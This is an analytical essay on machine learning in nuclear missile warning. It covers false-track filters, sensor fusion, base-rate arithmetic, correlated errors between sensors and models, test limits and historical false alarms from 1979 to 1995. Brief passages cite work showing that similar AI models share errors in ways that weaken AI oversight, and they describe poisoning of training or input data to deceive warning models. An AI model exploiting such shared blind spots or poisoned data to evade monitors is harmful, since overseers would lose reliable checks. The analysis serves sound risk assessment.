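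It is also unclear what happens to a track that the filter rejects. Sodders writes that the software will reduce the number of false events that operators see, which suggests that it hides some tracks. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing the software, told C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, that the software marks a track as doubtful and still shows it to the operator, who decides. Both descriptions could be accurate if the software hides obvious false events and shows doubtful ones. The difference matters if the software rejects a real missile, because the operator can correct the mistake only if the track appears on the screen.

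Stengel also explained that the problem is growing because better sensors are more sensitive and so produce more false tracks. When a country develops a new weapon, Northrop has to add it to the training examples so that the software can recognise it.

No public announcement appears to confirm that the filter entered service. Sodders expected the Space Force to accept it for operations by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that it would go into use in the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System in 2025. The Space Force changed the software in those ground stations later that year.

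### FORGE, the new ground system

The new system is called Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution, or FORGE. The squadron that runs missile warning at Buckley accepted the hardware in April 2024. It accepted the second delivery on 23 September 2025, according to Space Operations Command, which then operated the Space Force's warning satellites. This delivery added mission data processing, the software that turns satellite data into warnings and tracks.

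FORGE consists of a common computing framework, the processing applications that run on it, a command-and-control system for the satellites, and relay stations on the ground. It will serve the existing infrared satellites and their successors in high, medium and low orbits. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, credits the new software with better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection, but gives no measurements.

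Neither command mentions machine learning in its announcement, but SciTec (2025), the contractor that wrote the processing applications, says it is delivering "AI/ML throughout the stack". It says this makes the system sensitive enough to detect fainter threats sooner and follow them for longer. In a later release, SciTec says it uses AI and machine learning to process data from satellites in all orbits, now including an experimental satellite with a wide field of view. Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite* also attributes the claim about that satellite to the company.

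SciTec's claim is probably true in some sense, since modern image-processing programs almost always contain some learned component. The Space Force wants the technology. A summary of its budget by HigherGov, which compiles data on government contracts, describes plans to combine infrared data from old and new satellites and to use automation and machine learning to manage operators' mental workload. But "throughout the stack" could mean anything from a small network that cleans up images to a model that decides which tracks are missiles, and these would carry very different risks. No one has said whether the false-track filter, or the data behind it, moved to FORGE.

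If Stengel is right about sensitivity, software that detects fainter threats will also raise more false alarms, offsetting some of the benefit of filtering them out. How many reach operators depends on which effect is larger.

Existing automation doesn't always beat a trained person. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a profile from the American military's own media service, credits one operator with beating an automated task in her unit's warning system every time, on both the speed and the accuracy of missile reports. The profile is flattering and covers only one person, and the task may not have involved machine learning, but it is still a reason not to assume that the machine must be faster.

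### What kind of missile, and where will it land?

Once the software has a real track, it tries to identify the weapon. Acceleration, burn time and brightness narrow down the type of rocket. Later in the flight, the path shows whether the payload is coasting or gliding. Bartusiak and colleagues trained software to tell gliders from ballistic warheads using pieces of their trajectories, and Baradaran notes that its accuracy improved as more of the flight became available. This is a problem for missile warning, where the answer is most valuable early.

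Some researchers go further and try to classify intent. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) uses 500 generated trajectories for each type of aerial target. The software divides each 20-second trajectory into one-second pieces, each with 13 measurements such as speed, turn rate and radar reflection. It labels the target as attacking or not attacking, and the right label can change during a flight. The label describes how one object is moving, whereas attack assessment in a nuclear warning centre is a judgement about what a government has decided to do. A missile test, an accident and the first shot of a war may all look the same in the first second of flight.

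Predicting where a ballistic warhead will land is mostly physics. The software takes the missile's position and velocity when the engines stop and calculates the arc. An error of 1 m/s in speed moves the predicted landing point by about 6 km, according to the standard equations for a minimum-energy path of 10,000 km. Near the end of its burn, a rocket might gain 50 m/s every second, which moves the landing point about 300 km farther each second. Even the best software cannot reliably identify the target while the engines are still burning, because the landing point depends on when they stop.

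Conventional software can calculate the area that a glider can still reach. A learned model might narrow that area by estimating which turns are likely, based on how similar vehicles have flown and where the valuable targets are. The smaller area is more useful to a commander but depends on a guess about the attacker's plan. Showing both would be sensible, with the full area labeled as physically reachable and the smaller one as a prediction.

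### Combining sensors, and the Pentagon's 2026 request

Sensor fusion can happen at any point along this chain. Conventional software weights each sensor's data by its accuracy. If one sensor is typically off by 3 km, another by 1 km, and their errors are unrelated, the best combination is typically off by about 0.95 km, only slightly better than the more accurate sensor alone. The larger benefit is coverage, because one sensor can pick up an object that another has lost.

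Infrared satellites depend on fusion for a further reason. A single satellite measures the direction of a heat source but not its distance, so it takes two or more satellites to fix its position. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) simulates 108 satellites in low orbit that take such measurements. In one arrangement, a ground station collects and processes all of them. In the other, the satellites share the work of assigning sensors and combining data, and the ground station merely receives the resulting tracks. Processing in orbit could save time and survive the loss of a ground station. But if only finished tracks come down, analysts on the ground will have no original measurements to check when a track looks odd. (That is an inference from the design, and a real system could send both.)

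In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which adapts commercial technology for military use, asked companies to propose software called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor data, maps and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of missile and space threats. It would have to distinguish between objects flying close together, attribute events to particular actors or weapons, and use new data to update its models of how foreign weapons perform.

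The request requires the software to display data within five seconds of its arrival, and ideally within two. The software must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal use and bursts of up to 5 gigabytes. Each output should have a confidence score, an explanation of the reasoning and a record of which data it came from. DIU asks bidders to show significant improvements over existing systems, but it does not specify how many false alarms or missed missiles would be acceptable or how closely a confidence score must match the true chance of being right.

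People would see the results on visual displays, and other machines would receive them through direct data links that could drive automated command-and-control processes. DIU wants alerts that work with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or an automated process. The request does not mention nuclear weapons, and Military Times links it to missile defence, where operators must decide quickly which targets to engage with scarce interceptors. Automation is much easier to justify there, but because missile defence and nuclear warning share sensors, an alert designed for an interceptor battery could reach a nuclear commander.

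The record of sources may be the most valuable item in the request because it could keep sensor fusion from undermining dual phenomenology. If software shows the satellite and radar results separately alongside the combined result, officials can still check that both sensors detected missiles. If it shows only a single confidence score, they may not notice that the score is based entirely on one sensor. As of early October 2026, this is only a request, with proposals due on 24 September, so it is not yet known how the finished product will display results.

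### The case that better processing lowers nuclear risk

One reason to use better software is the growing workload of missile-warning staff. People have caught past false warnings in time, but they had fewer sensors to monitor than staff soon will. Breaking Defense (2026) reports plans for some 30 missile-tracking satellites in medium orbit, with the first nine due to launch in early 2027, and a request to more than double spending on the low-orbit tracking satellites, to $3.56 billion. More satellites will mean more candidate events, and a regional war would add real launches. Staff who have to clear a false track every few minutes will have less attention left for an unusual track that matters. A filter that gave them half an hour for each track would make a mistake less likely, even if it made no decisions.

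Better tracking could also give leaders a reason to wait. For an intercontinental glider, the deadline for launch under attack (about minute 15) comes well before radar could confirm the attack. Low-orbit satellites with good tracking software could follow the weapon from the start of its glide, at about minute ten. If they showed by minute 13 that it could no longer reach the missile silos, the president would not need to fire early to save the missiles in them. If an alarm were false, several satellites observing the same place and detecting nothing would be strong evidence against it.

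This is a good argument, and it probably holds for false alarms that start in a sensor. It is less convincing for the alarms of 1979 and 1980, which began further along the system, where a filter for satellite tracks would not have caught them. No sensor had detected an attack in either case, so software that compared the warning display with the original sensor data might have caught both errors within seconds. Such software may not need machine learning.

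Machine learning also saves less time than the speed of the software suggests. In Blair's timeline, the warning teams report three minutes after the first detection. Cutting five seconds from the processing changes little, and even instant processing could not predict the target before the engines stop, which may be after the teams report. Machine learning could therefore save perhaps a minute or two in a ballistic attack. It could save more in a glider attack, because better tracking could in principle recover the missing information.

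For a state with submarines at sea, it may make sense to give software more freedom to cast doubt on a warning than to raise one. If the software wrongly doubted a real attack, the state could lose its silo missiles but still retaliate with its submarines, whereas if it wrongly confirmed a false warning, the state could start a nuclear war. An early-warning system could let software flag contradictions at any time but require people and two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. A state that relied mainly on silos would find this arrangement harder to accept, because it could lose most of its force if software wrongly cast doubt on an attack for a few minutes.

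Any minutes that better processing saves will help only if leaders can use them to think. A military that trusts its new tracking might stop waiting for the radars to confirm an attack, and leaders would then have as little time as before and one less check on the warning.

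## How can the software be wrong, and can its error rate be known?

Warning software can miss a real missile or report one that doesn't exist. Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system could give far more false attack warnings than true ones.

### A worked example

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 274 years. Suppose also that a satellite warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and falsely reports an attack on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. These figures are illustrative. The real error rates are secret, if anyone knows them, and nobody knows the real chance of an attack.

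Over ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false warnings, because almost all of those days are peaceful. Only 99 of its 1,099 warnings would be true, so a warning would mean an attack with a probability of about 9 percent. As a formula (Bayes' rule),

P(attack, given a warning) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate (how common attacks are before any sensor evidence), d is the share of attacks the system detects and f is the daily chance of a false warning. Perfect detection would barely change the result. Cutting false warnings tenfold would raise it to about 50 percent.

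Designers of other alarms have the same problem. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) revisited a warning from 2000 that software that detects computer break-ins is useful only if its false-alarm rate is very low. He found that most machine-learning detectors still raised about one false alarm per hundred harmless events, and only rare exceptions got down to one in a thousand.

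The base rate also changes with events. In a severe crisis the daily chance of attack might be 1 in 1,000, and the same satellite warning would then have about a 91 percent chance of being correct. But a crisis may also bring more missile launches and more mistakes. If the false-warning rate also rose tenfold, that chance would fall to about 50 percent.

### When two sensors make the same mistake

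Dual phenomenology is supposed to solve this problem. If a radar system had the same error rates as the satellites, and its mistakes were independent of theirs, about 98 of the 100 attacks would trigger both systems. Only one in 10,000 of the satellites' false warnings would coincide with a false radar warning, so the probability that a double warning meant a real attack would be about 99.9 percent.

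If 10 percent of the satellites' false warnings also appeared on the radar, there would be 100 false double warnings and 98 true ones, and the probability that a double warning is real would fall to about 50 percent. The radar would be as accurate as before, so testing the two systems separately would not reveal the problem.

| Share of the satellites' false warnings that the radar repeats | False double warnings in ten million days | Chance that a double warning is an attack |
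|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (unrelated errors) | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 99% |
| 1% | 10 | 91% |
| 10% | 100 | About 50% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 9% |

Machine learning could create this overlap even if the sensors are independent. Suppose one neural network processes both streams of data. If a strong infrared signal nearly always came with a real missile in its training examples, the network may learn to classify a doubtful radar echo as a missile whenever the infrared signal is strong. Two separate networks can also share a mistake if they learned from the same examples. If analysts mislabelled some kind of track, or a simulation left out some kind of decoy, both networks will learn the error.

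Software might also use the satellite track to tell the radar where to look and lower the radar's detection threshold there. That would help with a faint missile, but it would make a false radar detection more likely exactly when the satellites were wrong. (All of this is inferred from how such software works. None of it is a documented fault in a warning system.)

There is good evidence that separately written programs share errors. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor, all working from the same specification without conferring. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. They ran 48 versions on a million random test cases. Two or more versions failed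 together on 429 of the cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Taking the majority answer of three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But if the failures had been independent, the average would have been below one (this follows from the paper's figures, though the paper doesn't report it). An engineer who had assumed independence would have underestimated the number of failures by a factor of hundreds.

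Buying the satellite software and the radar software from different companies might not prevent shared errors either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that language models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The more accurate models also made more similar errors, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports. Missile classifiers are much narrower than language models and may behave differently, so these findings are a reason to measure how often the classifiers' errors overlap, but they can't be used to estimate it.

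*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even very different models will fail together if they all receive the same bad data. A warning centre with separate satellite and radar models would still be exposed to this failure if both data streams first passed through the same faulty computer.

False attack warnings are too rare for anyone to measure the overlap by waiting for them. Even in the 10 percent case, a false double warning would come only once every 274 years. Individual false tracks are much more common, so engineers could check every false satellite track within a radar's view and count how often the radar software also reported a missile there. This test would be inexpensive and useful, but engineers would learn less from it about rare software failures that produce a whole false attack at once.

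### What a test with no misses can show

The Space Force's false-track filter discarded no real events in its trial on 100,000 tracks. If those tracks matched the operational ratio Sodders reports, 1,200 false alarms for every real event, they included only about 83 real events.

If the software misses each real event with probability p, and the misses are independent, the chance of no misses in n events is

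P(no misses) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Software with a true miss rate of 1 percent would still have a 43 percent chance of missing nothing in a test on 83 events. The upper limit is usually set at the miss rate that would produce such a result only 5 percent of the time, which here is 1 − 0.05^(1/83), or about 3.5 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the study would therefore be consistent with software that misses one real missile in 28. The rule of three, a common shortcut that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions, approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of events.

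| Real events tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 83 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% |

The true figure may be much better than 3.5 percent. Engineers often add extra examples of rare cases, and if half the tracks in the study were real, it provided very strong evidence. The Space Force could settle this by publishing the share of tracks that were real.

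Gathering 3,000 real events would take about 46 years at the rate implied by Sodders's figures, but at most 17 months at the rate implied by Hayes's count of missiles at Buckley.

The events used to measure the error rate also have to resemble those the software would face in a nuclear attack. Data from three thousand short-range rockets fired in a regional war would be of little use for estimating how often the software would misjudge an intercontinental glider. The number of tests needed also rises quickly as the standard gets stricter. Showing that false double warnings happen on fewer than one day in 100,000 would take about 300,000 days without one, or 820 years.

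A miss rate of 3.5 percent would matter little in a large attack if the misses were unrelated, since the software would still report hundreds of other missiles. It would matter more in a strike with one or two missiles. A large attack becomes a problem if many misses share a cause, such as a new type of missile that the software rejects every time.

### A missile is not an attack

The false-track study tested only whether software could recognise missiles. Attack assessment is harder because there has never been a nuclear missile attack for software to learn from, whereas it can learn to recognise missiles from many tests, space launches and wartime firings. A program that always answered "no attack" would therefore be correct about every case in the historical record.

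Agahi argues that telling a genuine threat from a harmless launch requires an understanding of the political and military context that AI systems may lack. In a background paper on AI and nuclear weapons, SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, says that software supporting decisions in a nuclear crisis would be at greater risk of errors and unpredictable results because so few crises have happened to provide data. Governments increase this risk by deliberately keeping their nuclear threats vague.

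One response is to invent the missing examples. The European Leadership Network, a nuclear-risk think tank, expects that any such model would have to learn largely from synthetic data. The American think tank SCSP (2025) has proposed a strategic-warning simulation that would use real data supplemented with synthetic data and run thousands of times to show how conflicts might begin. SCSP's wider plan treats model outputs as data points for an analyst, which seems sensible. Simulations can suggest possibilities that analysts had missed, but if one produces a surprise attack in 2 percent of its runs, that figure comes from its designers' assumptions about how leaders behave.

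The historical record can't supply the base rate either. No state has attacked another with nuclear missiles in the roughly 24,000 days since 1960. By the rule of three, this excludes only attack rates above about 1 in 8,000 a day, and that assumes the danger was the same every day. With the sensor figures from the worked example, the probability that a single satellite warning meant a real attack would be 55 percent if the base rate were 1 in 8,000, and 1 percent if it were 1 in a million. Improving the sensors wouldn't help officials determine which of these base rates to use.

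### Unfamiliar weapons and simulated examples

Missile recognition is easier to test, but a test measures performance only under the conditions it includes. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, trained detectors on one public collection of infrared images and tested them on another. One network, DNANet, detected between 72 and 95 percent of the small targets, depending on which two collections they used.

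Part of that range arises because some collections are harder than others, so a fairer comparison uses the same test images. When Lu, Li and colleagues trained and tested DNANet on a single collection (*Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection*, 2025), the network found 94 percent of the targets, with a false-alarm rate of 19 per million. When Fu and colleagues trained it on different data and tested it on that collection, it found 80 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 58 per million. The two teams may have trained the network differently, so the size of the gap is approximate.

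More varied training data can make a network worse, although it should help. When Lu and colleagues added a second collection of images to the training set and retested five networks on the original collection, four raised more false alarms than before, and one, UIU-Net, went from 62 per million to about 7,000. Engineers who add a new weapon to a missile-warning model's training examples have therefore made a new model, and they should not assume that the old test results still hold.

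These tests used tiny targets in single images. Unfamiliar conditions are less likely to hide an intercontinental launch, because a large rocket's plume is far brighter and warning software can follow it from one image to the next. Such conditions are a bigger worry when tracking a dim glider late in its flight.

Simulation is the obvious source of training examples for a foreign glider that has flown only a few times. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) examined how far simulated images can replace real ones. They made 20,000 simulated thermal images of small drones, trained three families of detectors and tested them on 3,000 real images. In two of the families, training on the simulated images alone never beat training on 100 real ones. In the third, the detector trained on 100 real images barely worked. But every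 detector improved when it trained on the simulated images first and then on the 100 real ones.

The artificial drones had realistic shapes, but their heat patterns were wrong. Real drones warm up unevenly and scored more than four times higher on a measure of sharp temperature changes. Liiv and colleagues made their backgrounds with a general-purpose image generator, and a defence laboratory that simulated the physics would probably do better. The results suggest that simulation could work reasonably well for missile recognition if there are some real flights to correct it, but attack assessment has no real cases to use in this way.

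### Sensor faults and deliberate deception

Sensors can supply bad data even when the software has learned well. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews faults in the cameras, laser scanners and radars of self-driving cars and sorts the causes into hardware damage, the environment, poor calibration, software errors and combinations of these. For example, a radar can show a ghost target when its signal bounces off several surfaces on the way back.

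Combining sensors can compensate for a faulty one, but Possenti and colleagues note that this doesn't identify which sensor has failed. A car may be able to still drive safely without knowing this, but officials in a warning centre would need to know which sensor to trust.

Agahi suggests that AI could catch false alarms caused by faulty equipment by looking for unusual patterns in sensor readings. This is one of the more promising uses, since technical failures have caused false alarms before. But a fault detector needs examples of faults, and Possenti and colleagues found that public driving data mostly cover bad weather and include few hardware or software failures, so they wrote 94 routines that insert artificial faults into recorded data. A warning centre could do the same with old satellite and radar recordings, inserting faults into both at once to see whether its software reports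 an attack.

Deception is harder to test because an opponent designs it. SIPRI describes two general methods, tampering with the examples a model learns from and tampering with the data it receives in use. The European Leadership Network warns that a single altered data point can compromise a system. That seems too strong as a general rule, since one bad example among 100,000 would usually have little effect, but a careful opponent would choose the example for its effect.

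An error rate from random testing doesn't apply when an opponent is looking for the error. A mistake that turns up once in a million random tests could happen every time if somebody learned how to cause it. Developers can make a model harder to manipulate, but SIPRI notes that this often makes it worse at detecting novel threats, and a new type of missile is one of the things a warning system most needs to detect.

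Such deception is plausible, but no test of missile-warning software against it appears to be public, so the risk is unmeasured. A nuclear-armed state has little reason to fake a nuclear attack, because its enemy might respond. It would have more reason to hide a real launch. A third party might want to cause a false alarm, but it would have to get into well-guarded systems or imitate a missile to two kinds of sensor.

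### Confidence scores

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it marks 1,000 tracks as 99 percent likely to be missiles, about 990 of them should be missiles. The confidence scores that the Defense Innovation Unit wants from its new software will be useful only if they are well calibrated.

Software that is well calibrated in the laboratory can be badly calibrated in use. Suppose engineers train it on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and it correctly gives one track a 99 percent chance of being real. The evidence then favours a real missile by 99 to 1. In operation, with 1,200 false tracks for every real one, the odds become 99 to 1,200, and the same track has a less than 8 percent chance of being real. Engineers can easily make this correction for missiles, because they roughly know the base rate, but they can't make it reliably for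 attacks.

Agreement between models can also lead to overconfidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading language models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the standard formula for averaging, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. A warning display would be misleading if it showed much higher confidence whenever three such models agreed.

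To test whether a 99.9 percent score is right 999 times in 1,000, engineers need thousands of cases with that score and a known outcome. They could collect enough cases for missile tracks but not for attacks, so they could not check an attack score of 99.9 percent.

### A fair comparison with people and older software

Supporters of machine learning can rightly reply that people and conventional software make mistakes too. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. bidt, a German research institute, compares missile warning to medical diagnosis, where trained experts still misread symptoms, especially when they have little time.

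The infrared tests also support the reply. Fu and colleagues also tested four older methods that rely on hand-written rules. On the collection where DNANet found 80 percent of the targets after training on other images, the closest rule-based method found 79 percent but had more than twice the false-alarm rate. The learned detector did worse on unfamiliar images but still outperformed the older method. A learned system might also help prevent a war. A War on the Rocks article, for example, considers an algorithm that offers strong evidence that a nuclear alert is false.

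Evaluators should compare a complete warning team using the new software with a complete team working without it, giving both the same recorded and simulated events. Rejecting the software just because it makes errors would be unfair. Engineers should leave some weapon types out of the training data and report the results for those types separately. They should also insert sensor faults and publish the number of real events used to calculate each miss rate.

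Two of the most important measurements are easy to leave out. One is how often the satellite and radar results are wrong together. The other is how often people and the software catch each other's mistakes. This matters because software with a low error rate could still make the team perform worse if its errors are the ones people find hardest to notice.

The comparison should also include speed. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats the timing of a warning as a balance between the risk of a false alert and the risk of a missed one, given how long the response takes. For nuclear warning, a team that took two minutes longer but removed most of the false alarms would probably be better.

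People may have the advantage of making more varied errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. At a correlation of 0.2, three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters, compared with 1.2 for the three language models. The advantage is probably smaller in a warning centre, where everyone has had similar training and looks at the same display. People can also take world events into account, though in a crisis those events may mislead them.

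The human record deserves the same scrutiny as the false-track study. People have caught every past false warning in time, but if there were only ten serious cases (a number chosen for illustration), the formula for a clean test would still allow an error rate of up to 26 percent, or about one in four. New software could start to build a record by running alongside the existing system, with its results hidden from commanders. It would process thousands of missile tracks within months, but a serious false alarm might not occur for decades.

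## Why is it dangerous to let a machine order a nuclear response?

If a machine could order a nuclear response, nobody could correct its mistakes. Four past false alarms suggest what kinds of mistakes it might make and how people have caught such mistakes before. The U.S. government has released many of the investigators' papers on the two American alarms. The Soviet and Russian alarms are much less well documented, and public accounts of them rely mostly on interviews and press reports.

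### 1979: test data on a live display

On 9 November 1979, the display at NORAD's command post in Colorado showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. The staff couldn't immediately tell that the attack wasn't real, so they began the procedures for a real one. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, although the president was not on board.

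The main official account is in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and silo missiles, noticed contradictions in less than a minute. They received some data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had not detected a missile. Senior officers then held a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president, and judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began.

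The six-minute figure is the Pentagon's, and sources don't agree on it. Brown wanted to reassure Carter, and other accounts are less comforting. A later posting by the National Security Archive states that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces went on alert, but Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, reports that missile and bomber crews did.

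Nobody established exactly what went wrong. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), the head of NORAD, wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD's earlier request for a separate test computer had been refused for lack of money.

### 1980: the faulty chip

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union. NORAD's screen showed no attack at any point, but twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen began to show one too. It later listed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already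 landed.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) found that staff at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and they differed between command posts. The alarm still lasted 32 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference had already started the aircraft's takeoff procedure.

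The fault was in a device that prepared NORAD's messages for transmission. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A chip worth 46 cents failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos. Engineers installed software to catch the error, but it failed to stop the fault when it recurred on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

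NORAD then changed the test message so it no longer resembled an attack report. SAC would also wait for a confidence report from NORAD or direct sensor data before readying its forces, under a rule recorded in the NORAD briefing paper *3/6 June False Indications*.

One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. William Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no missiles.

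The National Security Archive's 2012 account, which follows a memoir by Robert Gates, dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the June alarm, caused by a chip, began shortly before 3 a.m. in Washington, while UPI (2019) puts the 1979 alarm at 3 a.m. at NORAD in Colorado, which would have been 5 a.m. in Washington. A chip that turned zeros into twos could also easily have produced the figure 2,200.

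### 1983: five missiles on Petrov's screen

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled the launch of several silo-based US Minuteman missiles. UPI attributes the alarm to sunlight glaring off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

In later interviews, Petrov said the system had reported one launch and then four more. He doubted it because he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and because he didn't trust the new satellite system. Soviet radars had detected nothing, but real missiles would not yet have been in their view. Petrov said he decided within about five minutes, when he thought the odds were about even, and became certain only when no missiles arrived. He had no power to launch anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done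 if he had reported an attack.

### 1995: a real rocket

The Norwegian alarm was the only one of the four caused by a real rocket. Scientists launched it from northern Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. It was larger than their earlier rockets, and its first minutes of flight looked to a Russian radar like those of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice didn't reach the radar crew.

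The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. According to press accounts, officers took about eight minutes to work out that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that Russia was close to launching, and there is no public official report to settle the matter.

### What would an automatic rule have done?

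The table applies five possible launch rules to the four alarms. The answers are inferences from the accounts above, since no state is known to have used any of these rules.

| Launch automatically if... | 1979 | 1980 | 1983 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a command post's display shows any attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a display shows at least 100 missiles | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| one kind of sensor reports an attack | No | No | Yes | Yes |
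| satellites and radars both report an attack | No | No | No | Possibly |
| sensors detect nuclear explosions at home | No | No | No | No |

Requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack (dual phenomenology) does well in the table, but partly because the table assumes that the machine reads the sensors directly. If the machine had received its data through NORAD's computers in 1979, the test scenario might have supplied both confirmations.

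The 1995 alarm is a harder case for this rule because both sensors could have correctly detected a rocket. Russia's satellites probably did not cover the area, but with better coverage they would have detected the rocket's plume and confirmed the radar detection. Agreement between two kinds of sensor is good evidence that something is flying, but it does not show who launched it or why.

American officers had faced a similar problem on 15 March 1980, when the Soviets launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during a submarine exercise. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, explains that one missile's early path looked as if it might lead to the United States. GAO expected such errors to recur because nobody can build a system that allows for every exception.

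Hart and Goldwater's figures show how many warnings people had to evaluate. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about missile displays and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four of these alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the conference that includes the president. All four came in the eight months from October 1979 to June 1980, and a machine that launched whenever officers thought a threat assessment was needed would have launched each time.

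In one of the four alarms, a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. This was probably the alarm described in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, in which Odom wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war in June 1980. GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgements are reasonable, since Soviet leaders could be alarmed by an American alert even if Washington was never close to launching. (Leonid Brezhnev had already protested to Carter about the 1979 alarm.)

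Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, thinks officials were too quick to conclude that the system had worked. He points out that the alarms could have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The Kuril launches came only eleven weeks before the chip failed. If both had happened on the same night, the sensors that reassured the duty officers by showing no missiles would have detected real ones.

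### How sure would a machine have to be?

Suppose a warning has probability p of being a real attack. If it is real, firing before the enemy's warheads land brings a gain B compared with firing afterwards. If it is false, firing does harm C. Firing early is better on average only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p / (1 − p) > C / B

If C is 100 times B, the odds of a real attack must be better than 100 to 1, so p must exceed 99 percent. If C is 1,000 times B, p must exceed 99.9 percent.

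B includes only what a state would lose by waiting, not the whole value of being able to retaliate. A state with submarines at sea would mainly lose the use of its silo missiles, which might prevent further damage by destroying enemy weapons that have not yet been fired. C is the harm of a nuclear war that would otherwise not have happened. A ratio of 100 therefore looks low for the United States. The ratio might be lower for a state that could lose all its weapons in a first strike, but C would still include the other side's retaliation.

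This threshold is hard to meet. In the illustrative figures used earlier for sensor errors, a single satellite warning in peacetime had about a 9 percent chance of being right. Firing on that warning is justified only if a mistaken nuclear strike does less than a tenth as much harm as waiting through a real attack. The table below repeats this calculation for a warning from both satellites and radar.

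| Share of the satellites' false warnings that the radar repeats | Firing early is justified only if C/B is below |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (unrelated errors) | 980 |
| 0.1% | 98 |
| 1% | About 10 |
| 10% | About 1 |

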